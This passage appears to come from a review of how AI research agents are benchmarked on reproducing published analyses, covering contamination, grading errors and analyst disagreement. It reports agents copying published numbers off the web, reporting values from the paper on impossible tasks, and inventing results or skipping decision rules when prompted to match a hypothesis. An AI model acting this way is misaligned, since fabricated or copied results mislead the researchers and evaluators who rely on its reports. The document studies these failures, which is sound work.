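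A second test compares papers from before and after a model's training cutoff, as Kohler and colleagues did with ten papers. Newer papers may also be harder, so *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, compares older and newer tasks of similar difficulty. Agents did not consistently do better on the older tasks, but the paper calls the test coarse because cutoff dates are approximate and the groups are small.

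A third test compares a benchmark's items with similar ones from outside it. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) adapts two such tests from coding benchmarks, in which a model must identify a file or reproduce a function. Items from the same software project serve as the comparison. If a model does better on the benchmark's own items, it has probably seen them before, but the result doesn't show how.

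For maths problems, researchers can write new questions of the same kind. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which accuracy fell by up to 8% on a recreated benchmark. A published study is harder to recreate. The nearest equivalent is to alter the data so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, which ScienceAgentBench and scBench-Long do in some of their tasks.

New papers reduce the risk that a model has seen the answer, but only until developers train the next model. A private test set offers a different protection, because developers can't adjust their agents to questions they have never seen. The CORE-Bench team kept one in reserve, to use once an agent passed 80%. The papers in it are public, though, and only the choice of papers is secret, so a model may still have read them. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types of contamination and argues that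 a private test set addresses only one. (The exact number matters less than the general point, since outside reviewers often disagreed about how to apply the categories.)

Neither protection stops an agent from looking up the answer during a run. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that web-searching agents score highly partly because of leaked answers. It recommends giving every agent the same closed collection of sources and publishing the web addresses each agent visits.

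The agents in Nadgir and colleagues' tests had full access to the web. In one run, GPT-5.4 couldn't find its data because the file links were broken, so it searched for the paper's published results and submitted one of them. It failed only because it had picked a number from the wrong experiment. The right number would have passed, and only someone reading the log would have known it was copied.

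Starace and colleagues searched the PaperBench logs for forbidden web addresses and found that only 10 of 646 runs (1.5%) had used one. That is reassuring, but the search would miss a copy of a paper's original code on an unlisted site, or code that a model remembered. They thought the models of early 2025 were unlikely to remember the code because the papers, which are from 2024, were so recent. They warned that this could become a problem with later models, and that warning now applies.

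### Why corrections usually raise scores

Correcting CORE-Bench Hard, SpatialBench and BixBench raised agents' scores. This may be partly because benchmarks fail good work more often than they pass bad work, and partly because auditors tend to look harder for good work that was failed. They are more likely to notice a strong agent's unexpected failure than a lucky pass, which looks like success.

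Some audits examine only failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed failed attempts at tasks such as using websites, and acknowledges that it therefore can't estimate false passes. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, started from one agent's failed tasks. Such an audit can raise the agent's score but not lower it.

Such a correction can make a score less accurate. Suppose an agent does sound work on 60 of 100 tasks, and the grader misjudges 10% of the sound work and 10% of the unsound work. It fails 6 sound attempts and passes 4 unsound ones, so the agent scores 54 + 4 = 58. An auditor who reads only the failures will change the 6 wrongly failed attempts to passes and report 64. An accurate score would be 60, so the correction moves the score from 2 points too low to 4 points too high.

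Audits that look for both kinds of error have more mixed results. Tu and colleagues report that corrections to ScienceAgentBench raised scores for some model configurations and lowered them for others. PaperBench's disqualifications could only lower scores. Nadgir and colleagues removed shortcuts as well as grading errors, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 90% on v1.1, compared with 95% on the hand-corrected original. The two versions contain different tasks, and a gap that small could be chance, so this is weak evidence that shortcuts had inflated the original score. But it suggests that shortcuts were not the main reason for the 95% score.

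Even Nadgir and colleagues audited failures more thoroughly than passes. People read the logs of every failed task, but read those of a passed task only if a language model had flagged it. A false pass that the models missed would have stayed in the results. Nadgir and colleagues point out that log review finds only behaviour that someone has thought to look for, and that some faults appear only in certain runs.

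In their second set of tasks, from other fields, the first review missed several faults. The team reviewed 30 candidate tasks using three combinations of model and scaffold, then removed, repaired and added some, ending with 24. When 12 more configurations attempted those 24, their failures exposed faults that led the team to remove another five and regrade one.

A log also doesn't record what an agent knew. An agent that remembers the published number can run a plausible analysis and keep adjusting it until the result matches, and the log may look like ordinary debugging. Comparing an agent's work with the reference answer won't reveal a mistake that appears in both the work and the paper.

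## What if the published answer is wrong, or not the only defensible one?

A published result can be a bad reference answer because the authors made a mistake, such as a coding error or a misprint, so a careful agent gets a different number. Even without a mistake, other sound analysts may have made different choices and reached a different number. A designer who finds a mistake can correct the reference answer, but when sound analysts disagree, the designer has to change how the task is scored.

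### How many published results contain errors

Economics offers the most evidence on errors, because many of its journals have long required authors to publish their data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, downloaded every package of data and code they could find for articles published since 2000 in the five leading journals. A language model reran the calculations and compared its results with the published ones. Across 4,452 packages, it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

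The 78% of articles with at least one mismatch don't necessarily reach wrong conclusions. An article and its appendix can report hundreds of numbers. If each number had a 1% chance of not matching, an article with 150 numbers would have a 78% chance of at least one mismatch (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). Some mismatches may also come from newer software or the model's mistakes. The count is provisional because Schwartz and colleagues are still improving the workflow and have covered appendices less completely than articles.

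Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes the results of a smaller check of the same kind of paper, which separated grave errors from minor ones. The Economist and Refine, a company that verifies research, ran the check on 100 papers. Refine picked them at random from those that the top five economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person then checked them for serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The other issues were matters of interpretation or inconsistencies between tables and text. Most of the discrepancies in the larger study are probably minor as well.

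Human teams have done similar work on a smaller scale. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Nature, April 2026) covers 110 recent articles that teams working with the Institute for Replication checked by hand. The teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. In the other cases, some code or data was missing, or the code didn't run or gave inconsistent results. The 85% rate may be optimistic, because the articles came from journals that enforce data sharing. An earlier version of the study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), reports coding errors in about 25% of the articles, excluding minor problems such as missing software packages.

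The two figures are compatible, because code with a mistake can still reproduce the published number. Coding errors are the bigger worry for benchmarks, since designers who rerun the code before accepting a paper can still miss them. An agent given the paper's code will then pass, while one that writes its own code from a correct description of the method will fail. Errors in published results therefore do the most harm in the most demanding tasks, where the agent has to write the analysis itself.

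Even a misprint can cause a grader to fail a correct reproduction. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and public support for social policy. The published table marks one coefficient with two stars for statistical significance, although its test statistic meets the threshold for only one under the table's own key. Every correct reproduction therefore had one mismatch, and would have failed if the grader had required the whole table to match.

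### When sound analysts disagree

Several research projects have measured how much analysts disagree by giving many teams the same data and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, which means slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, which means almost three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

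Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) did the same with brain scans in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*. Seventy teams tested nine hypotheses about which parts of the brain respond when people decide whether to gamble, and no two analysed the scans in the same way. On five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a significant result and the rest did not. Some teams reached opposite answers even though their maps of brain activity were very similar until the last steps of the analysis.

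In the third project, *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (Breznau and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams used survey data to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In a random sample of 20 teams, they found that, for the average team, 59% of the statistical models showed no clear effect, 22% showed a significant negative effect and 19% a significant positive one. The share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

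Suppose a designer built a task from the red-card data and used whichever team's estimate was published as the reference answer, with a tolerance of 5%. If the published paper came from a team with the median estimate, the grader would accept answers from 1.24 to 1.38. If it came from the team that got 2.93, the grader would accept answers from 2.78 to 3.08, and a team with the median estimate would fail.

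Some teams probably made mistakes, and some may have understood the question differently, so not all of this spread comes from defensible choices. An analysis's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, and a loosely worded question can have several. In the tutoring study, an analyst who keeps the 20 low attenders is estimating the effect of offering pupils a place in the scheme, while the economist who drops them is trying to estimate the effect of attending it. The answers of 2.4 and 3.4 are estimates of different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. A task that named the estimand would remove this kind of disagreement without telling the agent how to do the analysis.

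The three projects also left the teams unusually free. A reproduction task normally describes the authors' method, so fewer choices remain. The Nature study is a better guide to how much a published result depends on those choices, because its teams started from the authors' analysis and changed parts of it. Of 2,695 reanalyses of statistically significant estimates, 72% gave an effect that was still significant and in the same direction. The rate depended on what the team changed:

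| What the team changed | Still significant, same direction |
|---|---|
| The outcome variable | 45% |
| The sample | 64% |
| The estimation method | 76% |
| The control variables | 78% |
| The main explanatory variable | 78% |

Each team chose its own checks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Dropping the low attenders is a change of sample, the second most disruptive kind.

These figures make published results look more fragile than they are. An estimate can lose significance through a tiny change in its p-value, such as from 0.04 to 0.06. The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% of the published one, and every significant result disappeared in only three articles. Published numbers therefore tend to lie near the middle of what reasonable reanalyses give. But the median doesn't show how far individual reanalyses were from the published results, and many could still fall outside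 a 5% tolerance.

Some published estimates depend heavily on a single data point. Schwartz and colleagues tested how removing one unit of data changes the estimates in 1,908 articles, and in 963 articles at least one reported estimate changed by more than 100%. Some of these estimates were probably close to zero, so a tiny change would be a large percentage. Even so, an agent that handled one odd record differently from the original analysis could miss such an estimate by a wide margin.

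### Benchmarks that include failures

Unlike CORE-Bench, some benchmarks, such as REPRO-Bench (2025), include papers whose results don't hold up. For each of 112 social-science papers, REPRO-Bench gives the agent the paper, its data and code, and a list of findings. The agent then rates the paper on a four-level scale from irreproducible to fully reproducible, and its answer counts as correct if it matches the human reviewers' rating. Much of the material comes from the Institute for Replication's 110 articles.

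*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent in the original tests was right 36.6% of the time. Picking a level at random would be right 25% of the time. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) improved on the best earlier system by 21.9% in relative terms. If that earlier system was the one that scored 36.6%, PaperRepro was right about 45% of the time.

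PaperRepro separates running the code from judging the results. One agent prepares the software and works out what order to run the scripts in. A second runs them, editing copies where needed to save any table or figure that would otherwise only appear on screen. A third compares the saved output with the paper and picks the rating, and a fourth writes a report. This split keeps thousands of lines of error messages away from the agent that judges the results.

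That judgement is hard even with perfect output. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reproduced table may have extra rows, different names or small rounding differences, none of which should count against the paper. They also found some mistakes in REPRO-Bench's human ratings and published a corrected version, REPRO-Bench-S, which groups the papers by how hard their code is to run. Reviewers can also reasonably disagree about which of two adjacent levels a paper belongs in, but the accuracy figure treats a rating that is off by one level the same as one that is off by more.

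*ReplicatorBench* (February 2026) tests a different kind of failure, using 39 claims from SCORE, a programme in which human teams tested published findings on new data. Twenty claims met the criteria for a successful replication and 19 did not, so an agent that always predicted success would be right 51% of the time. Each human team preregistered its study, recording its methods and criteria for success before seeing the results. This makes the reference answer much less arbitrary, because the team couldn't choose its method to suit the outcome. Most criteria required a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

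Nguyen and colleagues also score the intermediate steps, with 3,128 checkpoints in all. The agent extracts the claim and the method from the paper, searches the web for new data, plans and runs the analysis, and decides whether the results support the claim. If the search fails, the agent receives the data that the human team used, so it can still complete the later steps. The agents, which ran on models such as GPT-5 and o3, were good at designing and running the analysis but struggled to find suitable data. Translating the original R programs into Python reduced crashes but sometimes produced wrong output.

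A sound finding can also fail to replicate by chance. A new study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five. Learning to predict "criteria unmet" is therefore different from learning to spot a coding error.

An agent can also reproduce a number perfectly and still be far from the real effect. *Most Published Research Findings Are Directionally Correct*, a commentary on a 2026 special issue of Nature about the reliability of social science, suggests halving published effect sizes as a rule of thumb. Rerunning the analysis on the original data can't reveal such an exaggeration if it comes from the sample itself.

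### What changes when the agent can read the paper

The June 2026 study by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tests whether agents can recognise an impossible task. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agent receives a paper's original code and data, without identifying names or titles, and must report a result such as a coefficient. For 211 of the tasks, the researchers ran the code three times by hand and got the same answer each time. The other ten are impossible because data or code is missing, and the correct response is to report that.

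Each agent attempted every task three times without web access. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, and GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex got 62.1%. The gap was wider for whole papers. Claude Opus 4.6 got every task right in 78.0% of them, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 35.8%.

Codex's score is surprisingly low, given that the same model and scaffold solved 97.4% of CORE-Bench v1.1. It produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because of missing R packages or file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. CORE-Bench's code comes from a site that requires a working software setup, while many of the packages used for these tasks were untidy. Codex also had web access in the CORE-Bench tests. But crashes explain only part of the shortfall, since Codex was right on only 75.5% of the tasks it finished.

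Alizadeh and colleagues checked in three ways whether the agents remembered the papers:

- **Date of publication.** Claude Code scored 93.3% on papers from before its training cutoff and 96.2% on later ones. Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%.
- **Recognising the paper.** The agents tried to name each paper from its anonymous code and data. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all right for six of the 54 papers, and Codex for none.
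- **Hiding the names in another benchmark.** On CORE-Bench's social-science tasks, both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. Without them, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

The first two results suggest that memory played little part, although a model could remember a result without being able to name the paper. The third is harder to interpret. Alizadeh and colleagues think that the names let the agents retrieve answers. Hiding the names may also have made the code harder to run, since Codex went from completing every task to giving no answer on 16.7% of them. Claude Code still finished nearly every task but got more answers wrong, which fits the retrieval explanation better.

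The researchers then added the original paper as a PDF. Overall scores rose slightly, to 94.5% for Claude Code and 65.4% for Codex. But on the ten impossible tasks, each run three times, Claude Code fell from 100% to 63.3% (11 wrong responses in 30 attempts) and Codex from 100% to 90% (three wrong responses in 30). The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper when they should have reported that they couldn't calculate it.

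This was not visible in the overall score. Eleven wrong responses out of 663 attempts lowered Claude Code's score by less than two points, and its gains on the other tasks more than made up for them. A benchmark with no impossible tasks would have shown only that the PDF helps. Ten tasks are enough to show that this happens, but too few to estimate how often an agent would do it in practice.

### Asking for a result that agrees

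People who request a check often hint at the answer they expect. In a further test, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave the agents the PDF and told them to explore other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the published ones. This instruction asks the agent to search until it finds agreement, even though it sounds like a request for a robustness check.

| | Code and data only | With the PDF | With the PDF and the prompt |
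|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code, impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Codex, impossible tasks | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

The prompt did Claude Code no measurable harm. It scored 63.3% with the PDF alone and 70% when the prompt was added. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the result as a fall from 100% to 70%, but the 100% comes from runs without the PDF. Codex got much worse with the prompt, going from 3 wrong responses in 30 to 12. The prompt also made Codex more persistent, and the share of tasks it failed to finish fell to 0.5%. The same pressure to keep working seems to have made it invent answers to impossible tasks.

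This experiment is weak evidence about searching through alternative analyses, because on the impossible tasks the agents just took numbers from the paper. The immigration study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues is a better test. They gave Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) the data and hypothesis from the project with 73 teams, and ran each agent 20 times.

With a neutral prompt, the agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human teams'. Claude Code ran 1,058 statistical models over its 20 attempts and Codex ran 359, about as many as 20 human teams. In 10% of its attempts, Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported. When the prompt told it to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, this rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Under this prompt, Claude Code tended to leave out the rule an agent would normally use to turn estimates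 into a verdict, for example that four of six must be negative and significant. The prompt did not reverse Codex's verdicts.

A milder prompt, which gave the agents the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration, changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Among the human teams, by contrast, researchers' prior views were associated with different results. The agents were therefore harder to bias through a stated opinion than through a direct instruction. The direct instruction led them to draw a faulty conclusion from sound estimates, so a grader that compared only the estimates would have missed its effect.

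### Scoring an answer that could have been different

The simplest way to deal with disagreement is to tell the agent which method to use, as BixBench3 does. The immigration study shows how much detail this takes. Agents given the methods section but not the code exactly matched the 2014 paper's coefficients about 1% of the time or less. Even with a description of the statistical model and the results, Codex matched an average of 39.4% exactly, and Claude Code stayed below 1%. With the code, both matched everything except the misprint.

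Much of the difference came from four decisions that the paper and its supplement never mention. One was how to treat the value 999,996, which the survey recorded as the income of people who gave no answer. Different readings changed the sample size by up to about 1,000 people. A designer who prescribes the method therefore has to find such decisions in the code and write them into the task, which means also prescribing any mistakes among them.

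Another option is to score the conclusion instead of the number, as SpatialBench tries to do. Given only the methods, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 69% of the coefficients in the 2014 paper, and Codex matched 78%. Both exceeded 91% once they had a description of the model. The conclusions held despite small differences in the sample that made exact matches impossible.

Bad analysis choices, though, often lead to the same conclusion as reasonable ones. Every reasonable version of the tutoring analysis shows a benefit, and so does the one with the sign error, which gives 6.6 points. If the task asked only whether tutoring helps, an agent that made the sign error would still pass. This approach works best when the likely mistakes would change the conclusion, which designers can check by making those mistakes on purpose and comparing the results.

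The remaining option is to accept several answers. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of defensible choices and reports all the results. For the tutoring study, assuming that any sound analysis must allow for the head start, it would give four:

| | Regression | Progress since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Low attenders dropped | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Low attenders kept | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A grader could accept any answer within 0.1 of one of these values. It would pass the agent that kept the low attenders for a good reason and fail the agents that got 4 or 5 by ignoring the head start. But the accepted range would be four times as wide as with a single value, so a wrong analysis would be more likely to pass by luck.

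Asking the agent to state its choices would recover most of what is lost, because the grader could then look up the answer for that combination of choices and accept only that answer. An agent that kept the low attenders and accidentally adjusted for reading scores would get 3.4, the published number. It would still fail, because the right answer for the analysis it described is 2.4.

The drawback is the amount of work, since five choices with two options each produce 32 analyses, and ten produce 1,024. Agents now make this practical. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) uses them to rebuild finance papers' data, reproduce the main estimate and then vary the analysis. Its rules are meant to keep the agents from steering their work toward the published estimate. The agent that rebuilds the data may check its work only against sample sizes and descriptive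 statistics. The agent that reproduces the estimate may not choose between two readings of the paper by checking which gives a result closer to the published one, and the auditor may not search for a closer match either. If the reproduction still differs from the paper by more than 10%, the multiverse starts from the audited reproduction rather than the published estimate.

Those rules would also suit benchmark designers, since a list of acceptable answers is of little use if someone built it around the published one. But the rules don't determine which choices belong on the list. In the red-card study, the analysts rated the quality of one another's methods, and the ratings did not explain why the results differed, so experts could not have used them to decide which estimates to trust.

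## Does a high score show analytic competence?

Even if a benchmark graded every task correctly, a high score would not necessarily mean that the agent was a good analyst. Many of the decisions an analyst faces have already been made in a published study, and an agent that reproduces the study can adopt them.

### The parts of an analysis

Analytic competence has at least six parts. The table shows what each would require of an economist who started with only the tutoring data and whether a typical reproduction task tests it.

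| Part | What the economist has to do | Tested by reproduction? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and estimand | Decide whether to estimate the effect of offering tutoring or of attending it | No, the task names the result |
| Judging the data | Decide which records to trust and which pupils to exclude | Rarely, since the paper or its code lists the exclusions |
| Choosing a method | Decide to adjust for starting scores | Only where the paper's description has gaps |
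| Carrying it out | Write and run the regression | Yes |
| Noticing that something is wrong | See that 6.6 can't be right, because the tutored pupils started ahead and the raw gap is only 5 | Partly, since the agent has to notice failed runs but not flaws in the paper |
| Knowing how far to trust the result | Report that other sound choices give estimates as low as 2 | Rarely |

When the code is withheld, as in Kohler and colleagues' study, the agent has to fill some gaps, but the source paper still determines the main choices. A few paper-derived benchmarks, such as SpatialBench-Long, let the agent choose the method, but they risk marking defensible answers wrong.

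### GeneBench-Pro: problems with a built-in answer

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) avoids disputed answers by using synthetic data. The benchmark, made at OpenAI, has 129 problems in genetics and related areas of biology and medicine. The agent receives messy data files, a short background and the quantity to estimate, but is not told which method to use. A typical problem has six points at which a plausible wrong choice would change the answer, and Li and Ho estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours to solve it. The agent passes only if every number it submits is within tolerance.

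Li and Ho argue that disagreement between sound analysts distorts benchmark scores more as analyses get longer. Suppose a sound analyst has a 10% chance, at each of six steps, of making a defensible choice the designers didn't allow for. Only 53% of sound analyses (0.9⁶) would pass, and the benchmark would look harder than it is. With simulated data, the designers can include evidence that rules out all approaches but one.

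Li and Ho base each problem on a kind of analysis that researchers do. They write a program that generates the data, including the faults, and calculate the result of the correct analysis on those data. The result can differ from the value they put into the program. For example, if they simulated a tutoring scheme with a true effect of 3 points, the correct analysis might give 3.4 because of chance differences between pupils. The reference answer would then be 3.4, because no agent could recover the 3 from the files.

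They then run plausible but wrong analyses and check that each misses the reference answer by a clear margin. In the tutoring study, the sign error (6.6) and the unadjusted gap (5) would have to fall well outside the tolerance. They also check that small differences in judgement, such as a slightly stricter cut-off for poor-quality samples, don't matter. Finally, they have current models attempt the problem and look for shortcuts and ambiguities. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, controlling the data also lets a program do the grading, so longer answers gain no advantage.

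One public problem concerns DRX1, an invented disease gene. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy, and even then the risk is one in four. The agent must estimate the risk for a couple in which one person, of African ancestry, has tested negative and the other comes from a list of possible partners. The risk is

chance of being a carrier despite the negative test × share of partners who are carriers × ¼.

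The first number should be 0.0396 and the final answer 0.00277, which implies that about 28% of the partners are carriers.

The hard part is estimating the first two numbers. The test is worse at detecting one type of fault in people of African ancestry, so an agent that used a single detection rate for everyone would get the wrong risk. Suppose that 20% of people are carriers and the test gives no false alarms. Someone who tests negative has a 2.4% chance of being a carrier if the test detects 90% of carriers, but a 4.8% chance if it detects 80%. An agent can also go wrong by mistaking similar-looking DNA for the fault, or by averaging over only the partners who took the test, who are not typical of the full list.

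Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, and Li and Ho withdrew two with fatal faults. The reviews show how hard it is to guarantee a single answer, even with simulated data. In one problem, the reference program did not use the standard method for comparing the genetics of two traits that it was supposed to use, so a correct analysis could have failed. In another, a reviewer pointed out a defensible alternative, which the grader now accepts. Of the 129 problems, 47 have had no outside review, and some of those may have similar faults. But the strongest models scored higher on those 47 than on the rest, so there is no sign that the unreviewed problems are unusually faulty.

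### Low scores and missed warnings

Li and Ho ran most models ten times on each problem, but ran GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 five times. The table shows each model's best result as of June 2026.

| Model | Pass rate | Problems never solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 67% |
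| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 78% |

An agent can be fairly skilled and still have pass rates this low. If passing a problem requires getting six independent decisions right, an agent that gets each one right 67% of the time will pass about 9% of the time (0.67⁶), and one that gets each right 81% of the time will pass about 28% of the time.

GPT-5.4's failures were concentrated in certain problems. If its chance of success had been 8.9% on every problem, it would have failed all ten attempts on about 39% of them. It failed all ten on 67%, so random slips can't explain most of its failures.

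Li and Ho think models often notice a warning sign but don't act on it. An agent may correct an oddity in the data and then continue with a method that the oddity should have ruled out. In one problem, the agent estimates how a gene affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six of the protein's fragments. GPT-5.5 found and removed four faulty calibration runs, but then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol also checked how each fragment varied with the gene, and excluded two that didn't fit the pattern.

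This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Li and Ho read selected runs and don't report how often each kind of failure occurred. They also relied on the models' accounts of their reasoning, which may be inaccurate. In the protein example, the published excerpt shows that GPT-5.5 detected the faulty calibration runs, but not that it detected the two odd fragments, so it may have missed them.

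### One model on two kinds of test

GPT-5.4 scored between 92% and 97% on CORE-Bench v1.1 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, depending on the settings, but its best score on GeneBench-Pro was 8.9%. An agent can therefore be excellent at rerunning research code and still fail most problems that require it to plan the analysis.

This doesn't prove that planning makes GeneBench-Pro hard, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. GeneBench-Pro requires specialised knowledge of genetics. Its designers deliberately made many of the problems harder, whereas CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results its designers could reproduce. Agents also used different scaffolds on the two benchmarks, and they had full web access on CORE-Bench v1.1 but none on GeneBench-Pro.

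A better test would give the agent the same GeneBench-Pro problems with the correct method written out. If GPT-5.4's score rose to 90%, most of the difficulty would be in choosing the method. If it rose only to 20%, the agent would mainly be failing to carry the method out.

### What simulated data leave out

Simulated data contain only the complications that their designers thought to include, so they reflect the designers' view of what is realistic. In one draft problem, a faulty formula made the correlation between children's and parents' genetic scores 0.38, which an outside reviewer recognised as too low. Li and Ho rebuilt the simulation, but they could not have corrected a mistake that the reviewer also missed. They acknowledge that their problems don't reproduce the scale, poor documentation and peculiarities of real studies.

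Requiring a single right answer also leaves out part of an analyst's job. Real data often can't settle a question, and a competent analyst will report that. In GeneBench-Pro, the data always contain an answer, so an agent isn't penalized for never considering that they might not. The instructions say that the quality of the agent's reasoning counts towards its grade, but the grader checks only the final values. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent knows how far to trust its result.

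### Real projects and new methods

In *ARE-bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) test agents on real research in progress. They collected records of researchers working with agents on their own projects and turned 75 of the researchers' requests into tasks. The agent receives the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project folder as it was at the time, including outdated files and failed attempts. An LLM judge checks about 16 requirements per task, and the agent must meet all of them.

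The best of seven models, GPT-6.1-Sol, succeeded in 66.2% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 56.9%. The other five were below 40%, although even the weakest met about 80% of the individual requirements. On average, the models met all the coding requirements in 71% of the tasks that had any, but met all the experimental design requirements in only 59% of the tasks that had those. Coding and design tasks had similar numbers of requirements, so design itself seems harder for these models.

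An agent can carry out a request and still damage the science. In one task, a program for matching images to three-dimensional scans had stopped learning, and two attempts got it learning again. One attempt met all 20 requirements, but the other met only 16 because it had changed how the program measured overlap and errors, contrary to the paper the project was based on. A scorer that only checked whether the program was learning would have passed both.

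Lin and colleagues also rescored the same work on fewer requirements. Three of the models scored about 69% when only the requested output and general professional standards counted, but between 28% and 40% when requirements from earlier decisions and project files also counted. The drop is not surprising, because adding requirements can only lower a score. But the extra requirements also revealed differences between the models, whose scores went from almost level to up to 12 points apart.

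These scores depend heavily on the judge, and Lin and colleagues have not yet tested its reliability against independent human grades. If a judge wrongly rejected 2% of met requirements, it would fail a perfect piece of work with 16 requirements about 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶). When two other models graded a subset of the work, they agreed on 93% of the verdicts. The same model was stricter in 648 of the 715 disagreements.

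ResearchGym's tasks are more ambitious because the agent must develop a new method that beats the existing ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent using GPT-5 three times on the problems from each of five machine-learning papers. It beat the best existing method in only one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In that run, the task was to explain predictions about data that change over time, and the agent also beat the paper's own method, scoring 0.589 against 0.463.

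The agents' ideas varied little. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on one problem and found that every proposed method took the same basic approach. Agents also missed obvious signs of trouble. One checked on a training run for more than ten minutes without realising it had stalled. These results come from GPT-5, which is now old, so they are a weak guide to what current agents can do.

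### How much an agent helps

Reproduction may be only part of analysis, but it takes researchers a lot of time. The randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues measured how much of that time an agent can save. Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of the 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, with two or three of them working on each paper, in 50 sessions overall. In 25 sessions, chosen at random, the person worked with GPT-5.4 in Codex. In the others, the person could search the web but not use generative AI.

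Some papers are harder than others and some people are faster, so the team fitted a regression that allows for both:

log(duration) = constant + b × (working alone) + paper effect + person effect.

The estimate of b was 0.7485, so working alone took e^0.7485 = 2.11 times as long. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. The true ratio is probably higher, because some sessions were cut off at three hours. The agent completed 19 of its 25 sessions without human help.

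The experiment has serious limits as evidence of practical value:

- The five participants were also authors of the study. They knew when they were using an agent and may have wanted a particular result.
- All five had master's degrees in data science, and the machine-learning papers had all won awards, so neither the people nor the papers were typical.
- Nadgir and colleagues measured time and not correctness. They had no verified results to compare with, only the published ones.
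- People who reproduce a study by hand may come to understand it better, and the experiment didn't measure this.

The saving may also depend on the scaffold. On CORE-Bench v1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some scaffolds also seem to encourage agents to repair the original code instead of rewriting it. Agents made direct repairs 82% of the time in Codex but only 49% of the time in CORE-Agent. Those that repaired the code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote it.

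The agents were very good at carrying out the analysis but poor at judging how far to trust the result, so a user could not rely on their stated confidence either. It averaged 32.1% on CORE-Bench v1.1, although they passed 93% of the time. Their confidence fell as more commands failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether they eventually succeeded.

### Can reproduction predict wider ability?

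The best argument that a high score can show analytic competence is that an agent will fail if it can't get its programs to work, however good its ideas are. A test of execution may therefore measure the agent's main limitation.

ResearchGym offers some support for this. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of each paper's central idea, without code or details. If a lack of ideas had been the main problem, these descriptions should have helped a great deal. On one task, which involved teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, the agent implemented the idea faithfully but reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the best existing method and 88.0% for the paper's own method. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was the greater obstacle.

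Their other results are less clear. With the hints, the agent completed 56% of the sub-tasks, about twice as many as without them, so knowing what to try may have helped a lot. Each hint result also seems to come from a single run, and the agent's scores varied enormously between runs.

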